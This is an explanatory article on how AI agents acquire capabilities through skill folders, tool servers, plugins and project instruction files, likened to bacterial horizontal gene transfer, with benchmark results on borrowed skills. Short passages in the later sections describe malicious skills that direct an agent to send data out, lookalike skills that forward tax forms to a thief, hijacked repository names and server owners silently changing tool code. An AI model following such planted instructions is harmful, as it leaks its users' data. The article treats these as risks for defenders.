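# How AI agents acquire each other's capabilities through skill repositories, tool servers and marketplaces

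## Agent lineages, shared skills and horizontal gene transfer

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act and the files it loads, such as instructions, memory and skills. Its owner can extend what it does without retraining the model, by downloading a folder of instructions that a stranger has published or connecting the agent to a program that a stranger runs. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced such folders through GitHub, a site where many programmers store and publish code, and found that repositories (projects' collections of files) acquired them about 2.2 million times in the format's first ten months. This count doesn't show how many agents use the folders, because a repository can hold one that no agent ever loads.

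Biologists have studied a similar process in bacteria for almost a century. A bacterium gets most of its genes from the cell that divided to produce it, but it can also pick up genes from other cells. This is called horizontal gene transfer, and it is the main way antibiotic resistance spreads.

An agent lineage is an agent and the copies descended from it, which start with its files and settings. In vertical inheritance, an agent passes a capability to its own copies or successors. In horizontal transfer, a capability passes between two agents, neither of which descends from the other. Two copies of the same parent can therefore transfer capabilities horizontally, much as two bacteria of one strain can exchange genes.

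### The parts of an agent

*Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from their own work, attributes general capability to the model, action to tools, procedure to skills, and continuity between sessions to memory. Engineers call the ordinary software around these parts the harness. At each step, the harness picks the skills and memories that go into the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), shows the model the tools it may call, carries out the call the model returns, enforces permissions, and adds the result to the context before prompting the model for the next step. A skill on disk therefore has no effect until the harness adds it to the context window.

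*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good deal of an agent's ability sits in these outer parts, and that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing what surrounds the model rather than the model itself. Its example is a programming agent that has to add a feature to a large code base, run the tests and submit the change. Without outside support, the model must keep the project's structure, its conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. The same model has an easier task if it has stored notes on the project, a written procedure and tools with strict input formats. The review makes an argument about design and gives no figure for the share of ability that lies outside the model. But to the extent that this argument is right, a lot of what an agent can do is stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

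The files are easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several OpenClaw agents, stresses in *OpenClaw AI Agents* how simple the arrangement is, since text files shape the agent's behaviour with nothing to compile, and either the owner or the agent can edit them.

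### What a copy starts with

Each OpenClaw agent has a workspace, a folder that serves as its home directory. The table shows what is inside and outside that folder, according to the *Agent workspace* page of OpenClaw's documentation.

| Part | What it holds | Travels with the workspace? |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, which load at the start of every session | Yes |
| SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | Persona, tone, boundaries, name | Yes |
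| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Yes |
| MEMORY.md and daily logs | Long-term notes, and a diary file for each day | Yes |
| Workspace skills | Skills for this workspace in particular | Yes |
| Managed skills | Skills in a separate folder outside the workspace | No |
| Configuration, credentials, transcripts | Settings, logins, past conversations | No; the owner has to copy them separately or set them up anew |

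To move an agent, the owner clones its workspace onto the new machine, points that machine's configuration at the folder, checks that the right agent uses it, and copies the old sessions if they matter. If the old machine keeps running, there are now two agents with a shared history. The new one has the same persona, notes about its owner and workspace skills. It lacks any skills kept in the managed folder, so where a skill is stored determines in practice whether a copy inherits it.

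The table leaves out the model because two agents can run on the same one without being related. At the Bau Lab, for example, Ash and Quinn both run on Kimi K2.5 but assist different people and have their own workspaces. A lineage persists mostly through its files, so it can continue in different software. Nous Research offers new users of Hermes, its rival to OpenClaw, a migration that imports an OpenClaw agent's persona file, turns its memory files into Hermes memory entries and copies its skills into a Hermes folder. The result is a successor to the old agent in a different harness.

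*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents OurArk, an architecture for personal agents. It defines an agent as a triple A = (B, S, R), where B is the body (code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests), S is private state such as credentials, memories and logs, and R is the outside model that does the reasoning. A new agent inherits only B from its parent. It gets a fresh S, a mission and its own identity, and the software won't create it if it fails the inherited tests. The new agent therefore has its parent's skills but not its memories, whereas cloning an OpenClaw workspace copies both.

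Zhao and Zhao also distinguish two ways a descendant may acquire changes after the split. It may review its parent's later changes and adapt one, which they call inheritance, or adapt a skill published by another trusted agent, which they call learning. A human decides whether to accept either change. Their evidence for these transfers is thin. They have tests that distinguish the two routes, but they have only one line of four agents (Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch), all from one development team, and have not yet run a complete transfer from discovery to adoption.

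Where memories do pass to successors, the pattern departs from textbook genetics. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026)

A survey of threats to agents that modify themselves describes inheritance between agents as Lamarckian, after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. A successor receives what its predecessor learned directly and undiluted, including private details about earlier users and any false memories an attacker has planted. Skills are passed on in the same way. If an agent picks up a skill and its owner then copies the workspace, the copy has the skill from its first session.

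### Borrowing a skill from an unrelated agent

Suppose an accountant has an OpenClaw agent that sorts invoices, and the accountant clones its workspace to set up an agent for a colleague. At first, all of the new agent's capabilities, except those that come from the model, are inherited vertically from the original agent.

The colleague needs to fill in PDF forms, which the accountant's agent has never had to do, but there is a skill for it. Agent Skills, the home page of the open standard, defines a skill as a folder with a SKILL.md file that holds a name, a description and instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts and reference material. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses a PDF skill as its main example. Anthropic's model Claude could already understand PDFs well but could do little to manipulate them. The skill contains a main instruction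 file, a reference file, a file on filling in forms, and a short Python program that extracts every form field from a document. Anthropic wrote the skill for Claude in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December so that other companies' agents could use skills.

The colleague reads through the folder, finds nothing alarming and copies it into the workspace. Her agent now has instructions for filling in forms and the accountant's agent does not, although the two were identical the day before. Neither of them descends from the Claude agent that the skill was for, so this is horizontal transfer. If she later clones her own workspace for a third person, the PDF skill goes along with everything else, and from then on it passes by vertical inheritance. (Whether the skill works as well with another model is a separate matter; the standard settles only the format.)

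No agent gave anything to another here. Anthropic's staff wrote the folder, and a person fetched it.

Skills are one of several things an owner can borrow. Another is a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. The tools are functions an agent can invoke, for instance to query a database or change a file. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the server may run on the agent's own machine or elsewhere. For example, the server for Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, runs on Sentry's platform. A remote server like this typically serves many clients at once. It is a live reference, because its owner can change or withdraw it while others are using it. The colleague's PDF folder, by contrast, is a copy and stays the same until somebody edits it.

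People find and install skills, tool servers and plugins through a registry, which is a public catalogue. A plugin is a bundle of skills, tool servers and other components that installs as one unit, and anything it runs has the user's own privileges. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched an official registry for tool servers in September 2025 and invited others to build their own catalogues on top of it. A marketplace is a registry with rankings, reviews or payment, though usage varies. Anthropic applies the word to any list of plugins for its programming agent Claude Code, "a catalog, not a hosted store".

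### Horizontal gene transfer in bacteria

Bacteria reproduce by dividing, and each daughter cell starts with a copy of its parent's DNA. Genes from elsewhere arrive by three main routes.

In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, often from dead cells that have burst. Frederick Griffith observed this effect in 1928 when he injected mice with live bacteria of a harmless strain together with dead bacteria of a deadly one. The mice died, and he recovered live bacteria of the deadly type from them. Conjugation requires direct contact. A donor cell attaches to a recipient, in many species by a thin appendage called a pilus, and passes DNA to it. In transduction, a virus that infects bacteria occasionally packages a piece of its host's DNA and carries it into the next cell it infects.

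Much of the DNA that bacteria transfer by conjugation consists of plasmids. A plasmid is a small DNA molecule, usually a ring, that is separate from the chromosome and replicates independently of it. The chromosome holds the genes a bacterium needs under normal conditions. Plasmids tend to carry extra genes for special circumstances, such as those for breaking down an unusual chemical, causing disease or surviving an antibiotic. They range in length from about a thousand to more than 400,000 base pairs (the units of DNA), and one cell may contain a single copy of a plasmid or thousands.

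Researchers in Japan reported in 1959 that antibiotic resistance could pass between different species of bacteria. Plasmids explain much of this transfer. A plasmid has its own starting point for replication, and the host's enzymes copy it, so it need not match or enter the new host's chromosome. Many plasmids also carry the genes for building the pilus, which helps them transfer again from the new host. Bacteria of different species read the same genetic code, and a resistance gene often works without help from other genes. For example, an enzyme that destroys penicillin will do so in almost any cell that can make it. The antibiotic then favours cells with the gene by killing neighbours that lack it. However, some plasmids cannot replicate in some hosts, and two plasmids with the same replication machinery cannot persist together in one cell. A population may also lose a plasmid once the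 drug is gone, because carrying it uses energy.

It is easy to see why people reach for the comparison. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) writes it as a formula:

$$\text{Agent}_{\text{new}} = \text{Agent}_{\text{old}} \triangleleft \text{ToolSchema}$$

The tool schema, a machine-readable description of a tool and its inputs and outputs, stands for the plasmid. The triangle means that the tool's inputs and outputs connect to the agent's own interface, since a tool that only ran alongside the agent would add nothing to it. The proposal also includes a gate based on permissions. Each tool declares the permissions it requires, so an agent that may only read files cannot acquire a tool that needs the network. The gate works only if someone has set limits on what the agent may do.

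The same scheme treats the model's pre-training as vertical inheritance. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it blurs the difference between sharing a model and sharing an ancestor. Ash and Quinn would count as close relatives, even though they have only a supplier in common. It seems better to treat the model as a third source of ability, alongside what an agent inherits through its lineage and what it borrows.

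### How much an agent's descent still decides

"Agent lineage" is an analytic term for sorting the ways a capability can reach an agent, and it does not imply that agents breed. People install and copy most agents today, and they mostly choose the skills too. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, adding a marketplace installs nothing, and the user picks each plugin. The Bau Lab lists one agent, Flux, that started through a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than through human setup. Flux would count as a descendant of Ash only if it started with Ash's files.

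If an agent can borrow capabilities, how much does its descent still determine what it can do? Suppose a company vets one agent carefully and then makes fifty copies. The vetting holds for all fifty on the first day, and it continues to hold if the copies never install anything, at least until the model changes. But if each team adds skills from public catalogues, within weeks a copy may have more in common with a stranger's agent that loads the same skills than with the other forty-nine, and its ancestry is then a poor guide to its abilities. The same doubt applies to the argument that AI may become subject to Darwinian evolution, insofar as that argument treats lineages as the things that compete.

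Horizontal transfer also affects how quickly one skill could reach most agents. A skill that spreads only by vertical inheritance moves as fast as people copy the agents that have it. Horizontal transfer can also bring it to agents that are already running, in lineages that have never had it, and can spread harmful skills as readily as useful ones. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send data out or take unintended actions, and advises users to install skills only from sources they trust. A catalogue can list a skill that fills in tax forms alongside a similarly named one that also sends the forms to a thief, and both install in the same way.

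## How each shared channel passes a capability to an agent

The colleague with the PDF forms borrowed a folder. She could also have connected her agent to a tool server, installed a plugin, or had the agent work in a code project that someone else maintains. All four bring a stranger's instructions or code into her agent's work, but they differ in how much of it is stored on her machine. That difference matters most when the stranger later edits or deletes the original.

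### Skills

Anyone who can write a text file can write a skill. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the SKILL.md file opens with a short header, which must contain a name that matches the folder's and a description of up to 1,024 characters. Below the header, the author can write instructions in any form. Everything else in the folder is optional. A small skill for expense reports might look like this:

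```markdown
---
name: expense-report
description: Turns receipts into a monthly expense report. Use when
  the user asks for an expense report or a summary of receipts.
---

# Expense report

1. Read every receipt in the folder the user names.
2. List the date, supplier, currency and amount of each one.
3. Convert foreign amounts to euros at the rate on the receipt's date.
4. If a receipt is unreadable, ask the user. Do not guess.
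5. Run scripts/totals.py to add up the amounts.
6. Lay out the report as in references/LAYOUT.md.
```

The description is probably the most important line, because the model has little else to go on when it chooses a skill. It should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. The project behind the format offers a program that checks the header and the name, but it can't check whether the instructions are any good.

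The author then puts the folder somewhere public, usually on GitHub. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected skills from three marketplaces and found that these sites mostly help people find folders hosted on GitHub. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to other people's repositories, but ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, reviews uploads and hosts the files itself. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions. Skills.sh adds a skill to its index when somebody downloads it with the site's command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on, so a skill can appear there even if its author never submitted it.

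Installing a skill means copying it. The listing *Claude-skill-registry claude-plugins-reference-2026*, on a site that catalogues skills, includes a command for Claude Code that downloads the whole repository into a temporary folder, creates Claude Code's skills folder if there isn't one, and copies a single subfolder into it. The copied folder has no link to the original repository.

Loading happens in three stages:

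1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text at the beginning of the model's context. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes).
2. When a task fits a description, the agent loads the whole body of that SKILL.md file, which should be shorter than 5,000 tokens.
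3. The agent opens linked files and runs scripts only when it needs them. In the expense skill, the layout file stays out of the context until the last step.

Loading only the names and descriptions of skills at first saves many tokens. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces and measured an average of 2,078 tokens per SKILL.md file. Fifty skills of that length would take up about 104,000 tokens if the harness loaded them in full, but their names and descriptions take up only about 5,000. Owners can therefore install many skills while using little of the context window, and some agents search larger collections automatically. However, a skill can also stay installed for months without the model or the owner reading past its description.

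Most shared skills consist of prose. In Cao and colleagues' collection, 63.8% of the skills contained nothing substantial besides instructions, and only 13.6% contained executable code. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 11.8% to 15.7% of the skills they took from GitHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, but in 44.1% of those on ClawHub, possibly because people write ClawHub skills for one agent program. A skill without code gives the receiving agent a procedure, which the agent has to interpret and carry out using its own judgement and tools.

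Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, propose a stricter definition:

$$s = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{T}, \pi, \mathcal{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the condition that activates the skill, $\mathcal{I}$ the instructions, $\mathcal{C}$ the circumstances in which it applies, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools it uses, $\pi$ the procedure for carrying it out and $\mathcal{E}$ the intended effects. Under this definition, a system prompt supplies only $\mathcal{I}$, and a tool supplies only $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{E}$. A SKILL.md file fits the definition loosely. Its description corresponds to $\mathcal{A}$ and an optional compatibility field to $\mathcal{C}$, but its body doesn't separate the instructions, the procedure and the effects.

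The survey adds a permission rule, $\mathcal{T}_s \subseteq \mathcal{T}_{\text{permitted}}$, that lets a skill activate only if the agent already has permission for every tool the skill uses. The file format doesn't enforce this rule. Its closest feature is an optional, experimental field that lists tools approved in advance for the skill, which only some agents support. In practice, a borrowed skill is restricted only by the limits the harness puts on the agent.

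### Tool servers

An owner connects an agent to a tool server by adding an entry to the agent's settings. The entry is a command that starts the server on the user's machine if the server is local, or a web address if it is remote. The tutorial *MCP architecture explained* gives an example of each, and its local example starts a file-access server with one folder to work in.

The client, which is the part of the agent's software that exchanges messages with the server, first requests a list of tools. A tool that looks up exchange rates might have this definition:

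```json
{
  "name": "get_rate",
  "description": "Returns the exchange rate on a given date.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string"},
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

With this definition in its context, the model can produce a call with the two currencies and the date filled in. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its code and returns the result. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2025), a call to a weather tool with the location "New York" returns text giving the temperature as 72°F and the conditions as partly cloudy. The model receives this result but not the code that produced it or the source of the data.

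Badhe and colleagues say a user can verify a tool before use because it has a schema, which seems too generous. The schema fixes the format of the inputs, but a server can accept correctly formatted inputs and still do something the description leaves out. The Model Context Protocol documentation is more cautious. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. A client can omit both safeguards and still comply with the standard.

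A local server typically comes as a package from a public registry. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* includes npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The code runs on the user's machine, where the user can inspect it or keep an old version. A remote server's code stays with its owner, so the user gets only an address, perhaps a login, and use of the tool for as long as the owner provides it.

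A July 2026 revision of the standard made it simpler for an agent to start using a server. Previously, client and server opened each connection by exchanging messages about what each supported. Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped this step, and every request now includes the protocol version and the client's details. A copy of an agent can therefore call a server immediately if it has the server's address and any login it requires. But the copy may not get the same tools as the original, because the standard lets a server vary which tools it lists according to the caller's permissions.

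Some tools have to keep track of information between calls. A shopping tool, for example, has to add each item to the right basket. The server returns an identifier for the basket, and the model includes it in later calls. If the owner duplicates an agent along with notes that contain the identifier, both agents could add items to the same basket. The MCP documentation advises servers with logins to check on every call whether the caller may use the identifier. On a server without logins, anyone who has the identifier can use it, so it should be hard to guess and expire.

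The owner of a server can also change its tools while agents are using them. In an example from the Model Context Protocol developer documentation, the owner changes the description of a reporting tool to "Run the weekly report and email it" and then disables the tool. Each change triggers a notification, and subscribed clients can then fetch the new list. Under the July rules, a tool list also comes with a period during which clients may treat it as fresh (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an agent may work from an old description for a while.

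These notifications cover only changes to the list of tools. If the owner rewrites a tool's code but keeps its name, description and schema, the list hasn't changed and the standard requires no notice.

According to Model Context Protocol, the official registry holds only metadata and doesn't host or run servers. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, for instance through a GitHub account, but the registry leaves code scanning to others. It also doesn't check that the publisher of a remote server controls the web address in the listing, according to the same source.

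The registry's maintainers can remove a malicious server's listing. But marketplaces keep their own copies of the listings and are expected under Model Context Protocol to refresh them about once an hour, so the removal can take a while to reach the marketplaces. Removal also doesn't protect an agent that already has the server's address in its settings, because the agent connects to the server directly.

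### From the GPT Store to plugins

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024 for publishing GPTs, which were versions of ChatGPT with a creator's own instructions, reference files and, in some cases, connections to outside services. Users opened a GPT inside ChatGPT, while its instructions stayed on OpenAI's servers. When the creator revised the instructions, users got the new version without installing anything. They could not download a GPT from the store and run it with another company's model.

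Plugin marketplaces for programming agents mostly distribute files. A plugin may include skills, tool servers, additional agents and hooks (actions that run automatically at set points in a session), according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*. A marketplace may point to code repositories or to folders on a company's own machines, and anyone can set one up for a small team or the public. According to Claude Code Guide, a community handbook, installed plugins go into a folder in the user's home directory and are available in every session unless the user restricts them to one project.

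A plugin can bundle a skill with the settings for a tool server it depends on. Step 3 of the expense skill, for example, needs exchange rates, which the skill doesn't provide. If its author publishes the skill in a plugin with the settings for a rate server, an agent that installs the plugin can look up the rates.

A plugin that bundles a skill with a settings entry for a remote server is harder to classify as copied or live. Both the skill and the entry are copied to the user's machine, but the entry only points to the server's address, so the tool behind it remains live. The copied files may also change. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists automatic updates and version tracking among the functions of a marketplace. With automatic updates switched on, a new version replaces the old files without the user deciding again. One update could both rewrite the skill and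 point the agent to a different server.

### Code repositories

A programming agent can also gain capabilities from software packages. If it has to read spreadsheets, for example, it can use a package made for that purpose. Depending on its permissions, the agent may choose and install the package itself. The package manager downloads a copy to the machine, along with any other packages it depends on. Projects commonly keep a lock file, which records the exact versions in use so that the next person to install the project gets the same ones.

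Many projects also include instructions for agents. The teams behind OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and several other programming agents developed an open format for these instructions, called AGENTS.md. A typical AGENTS.md file lists the project's setup commands, style rules and tests, and it applies to any agent that works on the project. An OpenClaw workspace has a file of the same name, but that file holds the agent's own operating instructions.

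Agents that support the format read the file automatically. A large project can have several such files, and OpenAI's main repository had 88 when the format's maintainers wrote their guide. The instruction file closest to the file being edited takes precedence, and the user's request overrides them all. If an instruction file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them and fix any failures before it finishes.

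When someone clones a project, perhaps to fix one bug, its AGENTS.md file comes with the rest of the code and needs no separate installation. Trusting the project also means trusting the instructions in that file, which is easy to do without noticing.

Capabilities of this kind depend more on where an agent is working than on the agent itself. An agent in the project folder has the team's release procedure and the packages that go with it, but in another folder it has neither, unless it saved some notes. Unrelated agents have the same instructions if they work in the same clone, but copies of one parent do not if they work in different projects. To predict what such an agent can do, it helps to know its working folder as well as its ancestry and installed skills.

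### What happens when the source changes

Copies and live references differ in who has to act before the agent's behaviour changes. Someone on the recipient's side must replace the file to change a copied skill, while the owner of a remote server can change it alone. Plugins with automatic updates fall in between, because the publisher releases a change and the recipient's machine fetches it. So do local servers whose start command names a package without a version, because a later download may bring different code.

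| Channel | What the agent gets | Copy or live reference | Who approves it | If the source changes or disappears | Do the agent's own copies inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes scripts | Copy | The user; some marketplaces also review or scan | Nothing, until someone reinstalls it | Yes, if the owner copies the folder that holds it |
| Remote tool server | Tool descriptions and results | Live reference | The user; the official registry checks only the publisher's name | The tool changes or stops for everyone | Only if the owner also copies the address and any login |
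| Local tool server | A program on the user's machine | Copy, which a later download may replace | The user; the official registry checks that the package and listing match | The installed program stays; a new installation may differ or fail | Only if the owner copies the settings and the new machine can get the program |
| GPT | Use of a prompt inside ChatGPT | Live reference | OpenAI and the user | The GPT changes or stops for everyone | No, since it is not among the agent's files |
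| Plugin | A bundle of skills, servers and other parts | Copy, often with updates; remote servers in it stay live | The marketplace's operator and the user | Updates replace the files; after a deletion, installed files stay | Only if the owner copies the plugin folder or reinstalls it |
| Package | Code for a project | Copy, often of a recorded version | Whoever installs it, sometimes the agent | Installed code stays; a new installation may differ or fail | Through the project |
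| Project instructions | Text about one project | Copy within the clone | The project's maintainers, and whoever clones it | Nothing, until someone updates the clone | Through the project |

Sources often disappear. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' indexes were no longer in the repositories the indexes pointed to. Some had probably only moved, since the researchers attribute the broken links to authors reorganizing their repositories. Cao and colleagues had to discard 2,067 of the 13,564 software-engineering skills left after their filtering, or about 15%, because the repositories had been deleted. A broken link stops new installations from that listing but doesn't affect copies that agents already have, which neither study could count.

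Listings that link to files hosted elsewhere have another weakness. If a GitHub user renames an account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different files at the address the listing still links to. Existing copies are unaffected, but the next person to install the skill gets the stranger's version.

Changes to a skill are harder to notice than its disappearance. Of the four marketplaces in Cao and colleagues' study, only ClawHub provided version histories, and most of its skills had not changed since their first release. The skill format doesn't require a version number. Someone who copied a skill from another site would have to compare the files or check the repository's history to tell whether the copy was out of date.

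Agents in the same lineage can come to differ, as an example with both kinds of source shows. Suppose the colleague's agent, A, has version 1 of the expense skill in its workspace and the address of a remote exchange-rate server in its settings. She clones the workspace to make a second agent, B, and copies the server's address and login into B's settings. Each agent then processes the same receipt for 100 dollars. Version 1 uses the rate on the receipt's date, which the server returns as 0.90 euros per dollar, so both agents report €90.

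The skill's author now publishes version 2, which uses the rate on the last day of the month instead. That rate is 0.92, but A and B still report €90, because each loads the file in its own workspace.

The server's owner then adds a 1% card fee to all rates. The tool now returns 0.909 for the receipt's date, and both agents report €90.90 the next time they process the receipt. No file has changed on either machine. The tool's name and description have not changed either, so neither agent has received a notification.

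The colleague then reinstalls the skill on A but forgets to do the same on B. A looks up the month-end rate, gets 0.9292 with the fee, and reports €92.92. B still reports €90.90. The agents started with the same files and still use the same server, but their amounts for the same receipt now differ by €2.02.

If version 1 contained a mistake, its author could correct the original but not the copy in B. To correct that copy, someone would have to know that B had it. The server's owner can correct or introduce a mistake for A, B and every other client at once.

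Finally, the author deletes the skill's repository. A and B keep their different versions and can still pass them on to copies of themselves. When the server's owner shuts it down, however, both agents lose their exchange rates on the same day. The instruction to convert foreign amounts is still in both workspaces, but neither agent can follow it until someone connects that agent to another source of rates.

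## Whether a borrowed skill works in a different agent

Besides a source of exchange rates, the expense skill requires Python on the machine and an agent with permission to run programs, because step 5 runs a Python script. The model first has to recognise from a two-line description that the skill fits the user's request. It then has to follow six steps in order, and ask about an unreadable receipt instead of guessing.

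*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding a relevant skill depends on both the model and the harness. The model judges whether a skill's description fits the task, but the harness determines which folders it scans, how it presents the descriptions and how many of them fit in the context. The same model may therefore find a skill in one agent program and miss it in another. If the library is large, the model also has to pick the right skill from several plausible ones, and loading the wrong skill can be worse than loading none.

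Agents tend to discover missing tools and permissions only partway through a skill. Without the permission check that Badhe and colleagues propose, an agent that isn't allowed to run programs could get through four steps of the expense skill before it learns of the restriction.

### The same skills in many agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills with 18 combinations of model and harness. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work, and each task comes with skills that suit it. Contributors took the skills from public repositories or wrote them from experience. A skill could explain how to handle a class of problems but not contain the answer to the task. Each agent attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked the results.

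The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, and the models came from companies including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. This is good evidence that a skill doesn't have to be written for a particular model to help it. The researchers did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so the results don't quite isolate the effect of the instructions. But extra text alone is clearly not enough, because when three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting a task, their pass rates fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below their rates with no skills.

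The gain from skills also depended on the harness. With the skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's own harness and 19.0 in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 also gained less in OpenHands, but the gap was smaller.

On average, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. To examine such cases more closely, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B), each in three harnesses. All nine agents did better overall with the skills. But on 32 tasks (37%), the same skills raised the pass rate of at least one agent and lowered that of another. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each agent had only three attempts per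 condition.

Borrowed skills appear to have hurt one agent on an exam-scheduling task. The task allows any method, but the skills recommend integer programming, which is exact and demanding. DeepSeek in Codex solved the task in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one attempt it got the formula wrong, corrected it, and spent the rest of its time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 in the same harness passed all three attempts with the same skills. Its solver also failed once, but it switched to an approximate method and produced a valid schedule. To benefit from a borrowed procedure, an agent apparently has to be able to carry it out or recognize when to abandon it.

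Stronger models don't always gain more from skills. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 gained more than Qwen in every harness. But in SkillsBench, which tested more models, GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.8, which started from a higher score, gained only 8.4.

### Finding a skill in a public library

In SkillsBench a person had already chosen suitable skills for every task. An agent that relies on public catalogues has to find them. Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos (2025), in *SkillFlow*, built a search system for this purpose, and the current version of their paper uses 35,129 community skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. The search has four stages:

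1. A language model turns the task into five search queries. The system compares these with the descriptions of all the skills and keeps the 1,000 closest in meaning.
2. A small ranking model reads the first 512 characters of each remaining skill and keeps 100.
3. A larger ranking model reads up to 4,096 characters of each and keeps 10.
4. A language model discards those that are off the topic and passes on at most five.

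The whole search takes about 35 seconds, and the agent then decides which of the results to load.

The researchers tested it on 65 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per condition. First-attempt success rose from 9.2% to 16.4% for GPT-5-mini in Codex, and from 6.7% to 17.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Both models are small, which helps explain the low scores. When the researchers skipped the search and supplied the matching skills directly, the Codex agent reached 19.5% and the Claude Code agent reached 30.3%.

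These gains are weak evidence about how useful strangers' published skills are. The researchers had added SkillsBench's own 229 matching skills to the library, and the system retrieved 61.8% of them. Most of the improvement came on tasks where it had retrieved one. The test shows that an automatic search can pick out a good skill among 35,000 others if the library contains one.

A second test used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for which there were no matching skills to find. Without any help, GPT-5-mini solved 34.8% of the 88 tasks the researchers used. With SkillFlow, it used a retrieved skill in 70.1% of tasks, but its success rate fell to 31.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos conclude that the library lacked good skills for these tasks. They point out that 33.2% of the SkillsBench skills include runnable scripts, compared with 13.2%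 of the community skills. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody had a set of good Terminal-Bench skills to try.

Cheng and colleagues tested public skills more directly. For the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, they searched for alternatives among 37,596 skills from ClawHub and a Claude Code catalogue, all with at least 100 downloads. They excluded copies of the benchmark's own skill. The table compares the public skill that a language model ranked most relevant with the benchmark's skill and with no skill.

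| Agent | No skill | Top-ranked public skill | Benchmark's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 18.8% |

An ordinary public skill helped two of the three agents, though less than the one chosen by hand. Qwen's loss was only two runs out of 69 and may be due to chance. The agents had instructions to consult the skill, so the study doesn't show whether they would have loaded it unprompted.

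A skill can match a task's topic but cover little of the work it requires. In one task involving laboratory results in mixed units, the top-ranked skill was a medical unit converter. It required the agent to know the unit of each value, but working out the units was a large part of the task. The second-ranked skill covered cleaning up incomplete records and spotting implausible values. When Cheng and colleagues reranked the candidates by how many of a task's operations they supported, the pass rate with the top-ranked skill rose by 4.4 to 5.8 points. They devised this method after studying the same tasks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

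### Skills written by one model and used by another

Many skills now come from models instead of people, and they may contain habits or wording that suit only the model that wrote them. Experiments this year suggest that this is a modest handicap for other models that use them.

In *SkillCraft* (2026), Claude, Gemini, GLM and Minimax each wrote skills while working on eight hard tasks, and then all four models used each other's. The skills that Claude wrote led to success every time, whichever model used them. Eight tasks is a small sample. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports a larger experiment on SkillsBench, in which skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pass rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with Claude's skills and 69.8% with those it had developed itself, so a skill of its own was better, but not by much. (These gains can't be set beside the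 16.6-point average above. As *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, SkillsBench has since changed some of its tasks.)

Other experiments found smaller effects. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) exchanged skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eleven of the twelve transfers did better than using no skill, by an average of 4.2 points. Again, each model did better on average with its own skills.

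*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tests the most recent models on robot tasks. On six easy physical tasks with five trials each, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13.3%), and in 21 of 30 (70.0%) once it had skills from GPT-6 Astra. In a simulator, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 12% to between 42% and 66%, depending on which of four agents had supplied the skills.

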